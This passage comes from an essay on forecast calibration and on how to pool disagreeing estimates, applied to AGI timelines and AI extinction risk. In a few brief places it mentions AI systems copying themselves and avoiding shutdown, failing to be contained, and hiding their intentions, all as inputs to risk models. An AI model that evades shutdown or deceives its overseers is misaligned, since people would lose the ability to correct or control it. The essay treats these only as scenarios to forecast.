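where χ² adds up the squared distances of the measurements from their weighted average, with each distance counted in that measurement's own error bars. If the error bars are right and the errors are independent, the ratio should be close to 1.

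Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, list three values for the speed of light that Birge discussed in 1929. In kilometres per second, Albert Michelson's was 299,796 ± 4, Jean Mercier's was 299,700 ± 30, and Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey's was 299,710 ± 30.

1. Weight each value by 1 divided by its squared error bar, so that Michelson's gets 1/16 and the other two get 1/900 each. The weighted average is 299,792.9.
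2. Michelson's value is 0.8 error bars from this average, Mercier's is 3.1, and Rosa and Dorsey's is 2.8.
3. The squares of these distances are 0.6, 9.6 and 7.6, so χ² is 17.8.
4. Divide by 2, because there are three measurements, and take the square root. The Birge ratio is 3.0.

If the error bars were accurate, three measurements would give a ratio this high about once in 7,000 times. Physicists of the period often quoted "probable errors", which have only a 50% chance of covering the true value. If these were probable errors, the ratio would be 2.0, and a ratio that high would occur by chance about once in 60 times.

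The Birge ratio shows that something is wrong with the set but not which measurement is wrong. Physicists have since fixed the speed of light at 299,792.458 km/s by definition. Michelson's error bar contained that value, and the other two results were about three error bars too low. A common remedy is to multiply every error bar by the Birge ratio, which would have needlessly tripled Michelson's. Birge instead went back to the original work and corrected Rosa and Dorsey's result to 299,790 ± 10. That lowers the ratio to 2.3, nearly all of which is due to Mercier's result.

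Modern reviewers do much the same. Europhysics News (1987) describes how reviewers prepared the 1986 recommended constants. The 35 observations they began with had a χ² of 106.6 and a Birge ratio of 1.89, after allowing for the several constants they were estimating together. They dropped 11 observations that carried very little weight and two older ones that were somewhat out of line, leaving 22. Dropping results that stand out lowers the ratio even if those results were right.

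The ratio can also be low when everyone is wrong. Measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s and 1940s clustered below the true value, and in 1941 Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which is about four error bars too low. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), a blog post by Anders Sandberg, reports that the dip led some physicists to suggest that the speed of light was changing. The measurements agreed in 1941, but the recommended value was further off than the weighted average from 1929, which was almost exactly right even though the measurements then conflicted.

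### How often published measurements conflict

The speed of light could be an unusually bad case, since it is a famous one. The Particle Data Group, which publishes reference values for particle physics, says its own history shows mostly "a dull progression toward greater precision". Six of the values in its graphs have moved outside their original error bars, but *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* notes that these are 68% ranges, so we should expect many misses.

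Bailey's survey is a better guide because it covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard error. If error bars are accurate and errors follow a bell curve, 4.6% of pairs should differ by more than 2 combined standard errors, and almost none by more than 5.

| Type of measurement | Pairs more than 2 units apart | Pairs more than 5 units apart |
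|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Expected if error bars are accurate | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Most error bars on physical constants were close to right, but a minority were far off. Two measurements of the same constant differed by more than their combined standard error 42% of the time, compared with the 32% expected from a normal distribution. However, a range covering 95% of the differences would have to be 3.7 times as wide as a normal distribution implies. For medical trials, it would have to be 1.8 times as wide.

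Measurements of more important quantities did not agree any better. The physical constants are among the most carefully studied quantities in science, but their measurements had some of the worst disagreements, partly because of Newton's gravitational constant. Quantities measured ten or more times showed no better agreement than the rest.

The comparisons between laboratories came out worst, and they are the only ones done blind. Each laboratory receives the same sample without knowing the expected answer or what the others have found. In physics, Bailey found that measurements agreed better if they were published around the same time, which he attributes to researchers' expectations or to shared methods. Some of the agreement in physics therefore probably comes from researchers knowing what others had found, as AI forecasters usually do. The blind comparisons may better reflect how accurate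 the error bars are.

Skill at judging one's own uncertainty also didn't carry over between tasks. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, their error bars were nearly accurate. When the same six did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in a salmon sample, large disagreements were much more common. Similarly, superforecasters' record on short-range questions may not show how well they judge their uncertainty on long-range ones.

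### Economic forecasters who agreed

Since 1968, economists in what is now the Survey of Professional Forecasters have given best estimates of US growth and inflation, along with probabilities over a set of ranges. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used the answers from 1969 to 1981 to compare the economists' disagreement with their stated uncertainty. The standard deviation of the best estimates was generally smaller than the average standard deviation of the economists' individual probability distributions, and the difference was clearest over short horizons. The economists therefore passed the test that compares within-forecaster with between-forecaster variance.

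The forecasters were still overprecise. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that US growth fell outside the survey's 90% range in 6 of the 18 years from 1993 to 2010, when a calibrated range would miss about twice. If the years were independent, a calibrated group would have less than a 1% chance of missing that often. The variance test can't detect an error that forecasters share.

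The clearest case is the recession that began in December 2007. A month earlier, the typical forecaster in the survey expected the economy to grow by about 2.5% in 2008 and thought a contraction unlikely. The economy barely grew in 2008 and was shrinking fast by the end of the year. These forecasters were reading the same official statistics at the end of a long calm period, so their agreement isn't surprising.

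Disagreement does give some indication of how hard forecasting is. In *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009) found that forecasters disagreed roughly 40% more about output, consumption, investment and unemployment during recessions than at other times, as measured by the width of the middle half of their forecasts. They disagreed more about inflation and interest rates when those were high, and considerably less in countries with independent central banks. The spread of forecasts is therefore a reasonable guide to whether times are uncertain, but a poor guide to the size of the next error, because a spread that widens once a recession is under way gives no warning to someone forecasting just before it.

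Energy forecasters did much worse. Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss nearly 400 official projections of US energy demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each projection had a central value, a lower one and an upper one. The forecasters hadn't attached a probability to the range, so the analysis assumed 68%. In the curve that best fits the results, nearly half of the outcomes are more than twice as far from the central value as the edge of the range is, when only 5% should be.

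The 1987 projections were generally closer to the truth than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the ranges. Four more years of information had made the forecasters more accurate but no better calibrated.

### Experts scored on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way to test experts' intervals before relying on them, for panels that advise on matters such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Besides the questions the panel must advise on, each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty from their own field whose true answers the organisers can look up. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

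For example, on 20 questions the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has missed four times with 90% intervals, but Cooke's statistical accuracy score is about 0.62, which means a calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 62% of the time. An expert with 5, 5, 5 and 5 has missed ten times and gets about 0.0001. The organisers multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's intervals are, and use the product to weight the expert's answers to the real questions. Experts with very low accuracy scores get no weight, however narrow their intervals are.

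Cooke and Abigail Colson reviewed 33 such studies from 2006 to 2015, which included 320 experts. About seven in ten of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, meaning their answers would have been unlikely if they were well calibrated, even though the questions were about their own subject.

Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when both were tested on the questions used to set the weights. That comparison favours performance weighting, because it tests the method on the same data used to fit it. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still won in 26 studies, on a measure that combines accuracy with narrowness. It won because its ranges were much narrower. Equal weighting did better on accuracy alone, which makes sense, since averaging people who disagree produces a wide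 range. So disagreement among the experts made up for some of their individual overprecision, provided the organisers gave every expert equal weight.

Nobody can use this method directly on extinction, because no questions with known answers closely resemble it. The tournament's 38 resolved questions come closest, but performance on them doesn't distinguish people with high estimates of the risk from people with low ones.

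### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Experts have argued about it for decades without seeing the answer, as they have about the date of AGI.

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published long interviews in which 16 US climate scientists each gave a probability distribution for the warming that doubling atmospheric CO2 would cause. Most had central estimates between roughly 2 and 4°C, with ranges that overlapped a good deal. One put it at about 0.3°C with a standard deviation of about 0.2, which left practically no chance that the others were right. The panel's central estimates therefore differed by as much as a factor of ten, but apart from that one scientist the panel was in fair agreement.

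Later assessments supported the majority. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Even 2°C is more than eight of the dissenter's standard deviations above his central estimate. He is about as clear a case of overprecision as this kind of evidence can provide. The disagreement was evidence of his overconfidence, but it was equally evidence that the experts he disagreed with were overconfident. A reader in 1995 who concluded that all 16 were overconfident would have been mostly wrong.

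The experts also erred by being too uncertain. In a second set of interviews that Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues published in 2010, ten of 14 climate scientists gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 ranges imply a lower chance, so by this standard those ten gave too much probability to high values.

The 2021 ranges used as the standard could still change, since they are also expert judgement and nobody has observed the true value of climate sensitivity. In 2023 James Hansen and colleagues argued for 4.8°C, which would vindicate the ten. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* mentions research on "negative learning", in which better data and models temporarily move a consensus away from the truth, as happened with estimates of ozone depletion. Progress was also slow, with the IPCC giving the same range in 2013, 1.5 to 4.5°C, that a US panel had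 proposed in 1979.

### How much of this carries over to AI

When estimates have differed by much more than their stated ranges allowed, at least some of those ranges have nearly always turned out to be too narrow. This holds for every kind of measurement in Bailey's survey and for the climate scientist at 0.3°C. Agreement, however, has been a poor sign that ranges were wide enough. Economists in 2007 and physicists around 1940 agreed and were wrong.

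The LEAP panel's scatter doesn't look extreme. On the variance test, its results correspond to Birge ratios of roughly 1.0 for the experts and 1.3 for the public, compared with 1.89 for the physicists' data in 1986. But forecasters who share news and arguments should scatter less than their own uncertainty implies, as the economists did, so LEAP's experts are probably somewhat more overprecise than a ratio of 1.0 implies.

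The lack of feedback makes overprecision more likely in long-range AI forecasts. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters as the standard example of good calibration, because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results. Forecasters of AI benchmarks are in a similar position, and the AI Digest respondents' intervals were only slightly too narrow. Nobody has had that kind of practice forecasting when AGI will arrive. Doctors' estimates of whether their patients would survive were reasonably well calibrated even though doctors rarely state such probabilities. This suggests that feedback may not be essential, although doctors do see what happens to their patients.

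Distance in time has a similar effect. Hammitt and Shlyakhter's model treats each stated standard deviation as too small by a factor that varies from case to case. In the model, the average factor is about 1.8 for physical and environmental measurements and about 3.4 for projections of energy and population. The energy projections looked only three to seven years ahead. The factor of 3.4 suits AGI forecasters who, like the energy forecasters, give a narrow range around a central scenario. It would be a mistake to apply it to the many others, including the typical LEAP expert, who already give very wide ranges.

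The comparison is weakest for extinction, because it happens at most once and a probability has no error bar. These fields can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth, but they offer some evidence about the lowest estimates. A physicist who publishes an error bar and assumes that errors follow a bell curve implies that a disagreement of more than 5 units has less than a one in a million chance. In Bailey's data, such disagreements made up between 2% and 12% of the pairs. The calculation failed because its assumptions were false far more often than one time in a million. Someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a billion is also relying on assumptions that could be wrong. These rates show that such an estimate is too confident, but not how much higher it should be, because a faulty measurement can miss by any amount in either direction, while extinction is only one of the ways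 a forecaster could be wrong.

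## How much to widen your own estimate when others disagree

In other fields, when forecasters disagreed by more than their stated ranges allowed, those ranges were usually too narrow. The most direct way to decide how far to correct your own estimate is to combine it with other people's. For a date or a quantity, this usually widens the interval, while for a one-off event it moves the probability.

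### Mixing your date with a panel's

A linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities, so its mean is the weighted average of their means. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, gives its variance, which in words is

pooled variance = weighted average of the forecasters' variances + weighted variance of their means

These are the within-forecaster and between-forecaster variances, except that some forecasters can now count for more than others.

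Suppose your date for some AI milestone is 2032, with a standard deviation of 4 years. A panel's mean date is 2045. Each panelist has a standard deviation of 10 years, and their central dates also scatter around 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years. The panel's pooled variance is therefore 100 + 100 = 200. If you give yourself 60% of the weight, the calculation is:

1. The new mean is 0.6 × 2032 + 0.4 × 2045, or about 2037.
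2. The weighted average of the two variances is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 200 = 89.6.
3. You and the panel are 13 years apart, which adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 13² = 40.6.
4. The total variance is 130.2, so the new standard deviation is about 11 years.

The table shows the result for other weights. The intervals assume that your forecast and the panel's are both bell curves, which put a little probability on years that have already passed.

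| Weight on yourself | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2032 | 4 years | 2027 to 2037 |
| 90% | 2033 | 7 years | 2027 to 2039 |
| 80% | 2035 | 9 years | 2027 to 2045 |
| 60% | 2037 | 11 years | 2027 to 2055 |
| 50% | 2039 | 12 years | 2027 to 2057 |
| 0% | 2045 | 14 years | 2027 to 2063 |

Giving the panel even 10% weight raises the standard deviation of your estimate from 4 years to 7, because variance depends on squared distances and the panel puts some probability on dates far from yours.

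You and the panel both give a 10% chance that the milestone comes before 2027, so the early end of the interval stays there whatever weights you use, and all the extra width is on the late side. With 60% weight on your own estimate, the median is 2034 but the mean is 2037. An interval based on a multiple of the standard deviation would hide this lopsided shape and start in 2023, so it is better to take the percentiles from the mixture itself.

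### How much weight you deserve

If the panel has 40 members and you give your own estimate 60% of the weight, each panelist gets 1%, so you count your opinion as much as 60 panelists'. Krüger (2024) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that equal weights are best when all the forecasters are equally accurate on average and every pair differs by the same expected amount. Someone with no special advantage over the panelists would then get one share in 41, or about 2%.

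Someone with a record can calculate a weight. Let A be the typical size of your errors on past questions, B the typical size of the errors of the panel's average, and ρ the correlation between the two. If neither tends to err in one direction, the weight on yourself that minimises the expected squared error is

weight = (B² − ρAB) / (A² + B² − 2ρAB)

If your typical error is 10, the panel average's is 8 and the correlation between your errors and the panel's is 0.5, your forecast should get about 29% of the weight when you average it with the panel's. If the correlation is 0.8, your forecast should get no weight, because it is just a noisier version of the panel's.

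Whatever the correlation, the formula gives you more than half the weight only if A is smaller than B. If you give yourself 60% of the weight, you are therefore claiming to be more accurate than the panel's average estimate. The tournament's early scores showed that this average is much harder to beat than a typical panelist.

A short track record is a poor basis for fine adjustments to forecasters' weights. *Forecast combinations* describes the long-standing puzzle that simple averages often beat sophisticated weights. The usual explanation is that the errors in estimating the weights exceed the gain from using them. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, so giving any panelist, including yourself, much more or less than an equal weight needs an unusually good reason.

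### When the mixture is too wide

Pooling calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast. *Forecast combinations* credits this result to Hora (2004) and to Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), among others. The pool's stated variance is W + B, where W is the within-forecaster variance and B is the between-forecaster variance. The actual squared error of the group's average is the individuals' average squared error minus B, or W − B if the individuals are calibrated. The pool therefore overstates its squared error by 2B, on average over many questions. Krüger proves the same for a large family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score.

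Hora also showed that a pool of overconfident forecasts can have about the right spread. By the same algebra, the pool's stated variance is correct when the individuals' average squared error is W + 2B. For LEAP's experts, whose shares of W and B were 49% and 51%, the pool is right if their standard deviations should be about 1.75 times as large. In the invented example, W is 49.6 and B is 80.6. You and the panelists can't all be calibrated, since B is larger than W, and the mixture is right if your stated standard deviations are typically about half as large as they should be.

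On short-range questions, people who follow AI do much better than that. The 80% intervals in AI Digest's survey contained the outcome 77% of the time, so they were only about 7% too narrow if errors follow a bell curve. A linear pool of such forecasts would be too wide. For long-range forecasts, evidence from other fields suggests that a linear pool would not be too wide. If the LEAP experts were as overconfident as Hammitt and Shlyakhter's physical measurements (a factor of 1.8), their pool would be almost exactly right. If they were as overconfident as the energy and population projections (3.4), it would be less than half as wide as it should be.

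A linear pool is therefore a sensible default for the date of AGI but too wide for next year's benchmark scores. Murphy and colleagues warn that their pooling method is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. The pool can also be too narrow when overconfident forecasters agree with one another, as the economists did before the 2008 recession, because there is little disagreement to widen it.

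### Averaging percentiles and trimming

Instead of averaging probabilities, you can average percentiles. The combined 10th percentile is then the weighted average of everyone's 10th percentiles, and the same goes for every other percentile. When all the forecasts are bell curves, the result is a bell curve whose standard deviation is the weighted average of the individual ones, so the panelists' disagreement about the central date has no effect on its width. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 years, and the 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2045, whereas the mixture's ran to 2055.

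Averaging percentiles suits forecasters whose ranges are already about right. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) uses it to combine weather models already calibrated against past weather, because mixing them would have made the forecasts too wide. Krüger shows that averaging percentiles also makes the combined forecast underconfident when each forecaster judges their own accuracy correctly, though less so than mixing does.

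*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares averaging probabilities with averaging percentiles, using two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging their percentiles gives a single peak in between, with thinner tails. With equal weights that peak is at 2, which is four standard deviations above the centre of the narrower curve. Suppose half of a panel expects AGI around 2030 because they think current methods are enough, and the other half expects it around 2060 because they think it needs new ideas. Averaging percentiles would centre the forecast on 2045, which fits neither account. Averaging probabilities keeps both possibilities, which makes more sense if one account is roughly right and nobody knows which.

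Trimming adjusts the width of a mixture by dropping some of its forecasts. Suppose five panelists have central dates of 2033, 2038, 2042, 2050 and 2062, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The full mixture has a standard deviation of 14 years. Dropping the earliest and latest panelists lowers it to 11, and keeping only those two raises it to 18. Researchers suggest dropping the extremes when a pool is too wide and dropping the middle when it is too narrow. For AI dates, dropping the extremes would remove the people who see something the others have missed, along with those who are careless.

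You can also reshape a mixture after making it. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) does this by passing the pooled probabilities through an adjustable curve, but the curve's settings have to be chosen from past outcomes. LEAP will supply such outcomes for its yearly questions. The date of AGI will have no outcome until AGI arrives, which is too late to adjust the forecast.

### Counting the same opinion twice

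The mixture formula is only correct if your estimate doesn't already allow for the panel's. For example, if reading the panel's report moved your estimate from 2032 to 2037, with a standard deviation of 11 years, combining it with the panel's again at 60% and 40% would move it to 2040, with a standard deviation of 13 years. The weight on your original view would fall to 36%. To avoid this, you can apply the formula to what you would have said without the panel, or keep your current estimate if you can't reconstruct that.

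Relying on the spread of a panel whose members learned from the same sources leads to the opposite mistake, because that spread understates their error. If the errors of 40 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two forecasters with independent errors. Such a panel deserves less weight than 40 independent forecasters would, and the range around its average should be wider than its members' disagreement suggests.

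Incentives can also distort the spread of forecasts. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the most accurate forecasters can encourage people to report more extreme numbers than they believe. According to *Forecast combinations*, the best strategy in a winner-take-all contest is to exaggerate whatever you know that others don't. That makes the average more accurate, but it also makes the contestants look further apart and more certain than they are.

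### Two ways to average a probability

For a one-off event, how far your probability moves depends heavily on how you average the estimates. The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. The arithmetic mean of these is 10.1%. The geometric mean of their odds is the square root of 0.0012 × 0.25, or 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%.

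| Weight on own estimate | Sceptic, arithmetic | Sceptic, odds | Concerned, arithmetic | Concerned, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 18% | 13% |
| 60% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 12% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

Using the arithmetic mean changes the sceptic's estimate proportionally far more than the concerned participant's. A sceptic who gives the other side a tenth of the weight has to multiply their estimate by 18, while a concerned participant who does the same only moves from 20% to 18%. With the geometric mean of odds, both have to move a long way once the weights are nearly equal.

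The arithmetic mean is right if you think one side's way of looking at the question is correct and you weight each side's estimate by the chance that it's the correct one. If there is a 50% chance that risks like this come true 20% of the time and a 50% chance that they come true 0.12% of the time, then the chance that this one comes true is 10.1%. The arithmetic mean fits the adversarial collaboration fairly well, since the two sides disagreed about which starting point to use.

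The geometric mean of odds is better if everyone is looking at the same evidence and making separate errors on a logarithmic scale, such as writing 0.04% where they might as easily have written 1%. It also gives the same result whether you average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both sides learn something ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic moves to 1.2% and the concerned participant to 71%. Their new geometric mean of odds is 14.8%, the same as you get by updating the old average of 1.7%. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the linear pool lacks it. The new arithmetic mean is 36%, but updating the old one gives 53%. These figures match only if you also shift weight towards the concerned participant, who had thought the news more likely.

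An estimate near zero can sharply lower the geometric mean of odds, while a high estimate can sharply raise the arithmetic mean. If nine people say 3% and one says one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.7%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.28%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero. If nine people say 0.12% and one says 20%, the geometric mean of odds rises only to 0.2%, but the arithmetic mean rises to 2.1%. The median stays at the majority's answer in both cases, which is useful in surveys where a few people may have misread the form.

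With more than two outcomes, the rule that corresponds to the geometric mean of odds is logarithmic pooling. It takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two forecasters estimate which of three beds has a monster under it. One says 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other says 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%, while the simple averages are 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. The first bed gets more than its simple average because each forecaster had nearly ruled out one of the others. The pooled probability of an outcome therefore depends on how finely the question divides the alternatives, which is not true of simple averages.

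### When to push the average towards 0 or 1

Averaging gives too moderate a forecast when forecasters have different evidence that points the same way. If two doctors start from a 50% chance that a patient is ill, and unrelated tests lead each of them to say 80%, the combined chance is 94%. Some forecasters therefore move an average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, which is called extremising. *Forecast combinations* reports research showing that this is not always appropriate.

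This adjustment can go badly wrong for small probabilities, because its direction depends on the starting estimates. For example, two experts might put the risk of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%.

- If they have read the same articles, the geometric mean of odds gives 17%.
- If they have unrelated evidence and both started from 50%, each has found evidence against catastrophe, and together they imply 4%.
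- If they have unrelated evidence and both started from 1%, each has found strong evidence for catastrophe, and together they imply 81%.

The experts' numbers are the same in all three cases, but pushing their average towards the nearer end of the scale moves it in the right direction only in the second. For AI risk, that push is justified only if you know the starting point and have reason to think that the forecasters' evidence is mostly separate. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had spent weeks sharing their reasons and still disagreed about the starting point, so there is no case for pushing their average either way.

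### Reporting how easily the number would move

Two people can both say 3% and differ greatly in how settled they are. They can show this by naming something they might learn, how likely they think it is, and what their estimate would be in either case. For example, one person might give a 10% chance that AI systems will be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory by 2030. If that happened, they would raise their estimate to 12%, and if not, they would lower it to 2%. These numbers are consistent, because 10% of 12% plus 90% of 2% is 3%. Another person might expect to move only to 3.6% or 2.9% in the same two cases. The first person should put more effort into finding out which case is true, and anyone relying on their estimate should check it again sooner.

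Giving a range of probabilities is a less precise way to account for disagreement, and it leaves open which number to act on. Suppose your reasonable estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is 1.4%, and the mean is the number to bet on. Two people who share these estimates will seem to disagree by a factor of more than four if one reports the median and the other reports the mean.

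### Weighing each step of the argument

You can average people's answers to the questions their conclusions depend on, rather than the conclusions themselves. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) do this in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* for a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They assume that an AI capable of improving itself gets built and that nothing deters it, and then ask about three further failures. The probabilities come from their own reading of the two men's arguments.

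| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI fails to develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% | 90% |

Multiplying down the columns gives a 51% risk of catastrophe for Bostrom and 10% for Goertzel. Averaging each step with the weights shown and then multiplying gives about 25%. Baum and colleagues side mostly with Goertzel on whether a weak AI could hide its intentions, because a web of lies is hard to maintain, and with Bostrom on whether an AI would keep its original goals.

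Someone who thinks one expert is better on engineering and the other on incentives can give them different weights on different steps. Weighting the experts step by step also shows where their disagreement matters in practice. For example, isolating an AI from the outside world makes it easier to contain but may make it harder for the AI to learn what people want, so the best policy depends on which of these steps is more likely to fail.

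The method assumes that being right about one step tells you nothing about being right on the next. With equal weights at every step, the result is 26%. If the same expert is right about every step, the result is the average of the two experts' conclusions, 31%. Baum and colleagues list larger problems. They set three other probabilities to 100% for convenience, which makes the total too high. They put little effort into the numbers, some of which could be off by several orders of magnitude. Both experts could also be wrong, in which case the risk could be almost anything. Baum and colleagues would ignore one side of a dispute only if its arguments are clearly too flawed to deserve any credence, which is a stricter standard than most people apply.

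### Whether to use such probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody should base policy on these numbers, even when they are carefully averaged. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. You can count similar past events, but none are similar enough to extinction by AI. You can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. Or you can rely on judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite as evidence the tournament, where the middle half of AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%.

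Narayanan and Kapoor think a good forecasting record doesn't help much, because ordinary scoring can hardly detect exaggerated small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. Averaging forecasts doesn't help either if most forecasters share the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bias is upwards, since people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to study it. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one.

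The point about scoring also applies to estimates that are too low. If a forecaster gives one in a million to things that happen once in ten thousand, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will happen in the first 1,000 cases and the forecaster's record will look perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor leave underestimates aside because they think the people asking for restrictions carry the burden of proof. A reader replied that if the risk is unknown, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, yet their essay says that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

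Their practical advice is to choose policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates. Suppose a cheap policy would remove a tenth of the risk and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.005 percentage points. It is worthwhile whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, so you don't need to average the estimates. Now suppose an expensive policy would also remove a tenth of the risk but has to lower it by at least 0.5 points. It is worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.12%, and the decision depends on how you average them, because it is worthwhile at 10.1% but not at 1.7%. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid this choice, since rejecting the policy means acting as if the risk were below 5%.

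### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, would keep the probability but ask for two more numbers, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and the strength of the evidence against it. Whatever is left over is ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Based on the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

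People who disagree about AI risk might agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how strong the evidence against it is. In Lohn's notation, a sceptic might have 0.05% evidence for catastrophe, 49.95% against and 50% ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.1% (the evidence for, divided by all the evidence). A concerned person might have the same 0.05% for, but only 0.15% against and 99.8% ignorance, which gives 25%, or 250 times the sceptic's probability. Nobody has asked the participants for these three numbers, so this is only a possibility.

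The extra numbers also make it harder to combine experts' estimates. If two experts are 15% and 20% sure of catastrophe, their combined belief is 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them, if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming, and that forecasters have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities.

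Decisions still need a probability, and getting one requires a convention for how to treat ignorance. The concerned person's 25% rests on only 0.2% of the information needed, and dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 50% instead. The three numbers are therefore most useful alongside a probability, to show how much new evidence could move it.

### Reasons not to defer

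Someone with good reasons for their estimate may object that averaging discards those reasons. This objection has some merit even from the group's point of view. Krüger shows that, on the Brier score, the arithmetic mean beats the average member by exactly the amount of disagreement, so a group whose members all copied one another would gain nothing from pooling. That is a reason to publish your independent estimate, but it doesn't necessarily mean you should act on it.

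To justify acting on your own estimate when others disagree, you need reasons that they lack or have misjudged. An employee who has tested an unreleased model has such a reason when forecasting next year's benchmarks, but someone who has read the same essays as everybody else and found them more convincing does not.

When people limit how far they will move their estimate, the weight they are giving the other side depends on the averaging rule. If the arithmetic mean is the appropriate rule, a sceptic at 0.12% who refuses to go above 0.24% is giving the concerned side less than a 1% chance of having the right approach. Under the geometric mean of odds, the same refusal gives them a weight of up to 13%, which is easier to defend. A concerned participant who refuses to go below 10% is giving the sceptics up to half the weight under the arithmetic mean, but only up to 15% under the geometric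 mean of odds. People who hold firm should say which rule they are using.

### A procedure

1. Write down your own estimate before looking at anyone else's. For a date, give the years by which you see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. If you have already absorbed other people's views, note roughly how much, and don't combine your estimate with theirs again.
2. Check that the others were answering the same question, with the same definition, deadline and conditions. Drop or convert the ones that weren't.
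3. Choose your weight. Without a record, start from one member's share, and raise it if the group learned from the same few sources and you didn't. Go above half only if you have beaten the group's average on similar questions.
4. For a long-range date, average the probabilities year by year and read the interval off the result. For a short-range question on which the group's intervals have held up, average the percentiles.
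5. For a one-off event, work out both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. Rely on the arithmetic mean if the dispute is about which approach is right, and on the other if people are judging the same evidence with a lot of noise. Don't push the result towards 0 or 1 unless you know the starting point and the evidence is separate.
6. See whether your decision changes between the two averages. If it doesn't, stop there.
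7. Report your original estimate, the combined one, and one thing that would change it, with the number you would move to.
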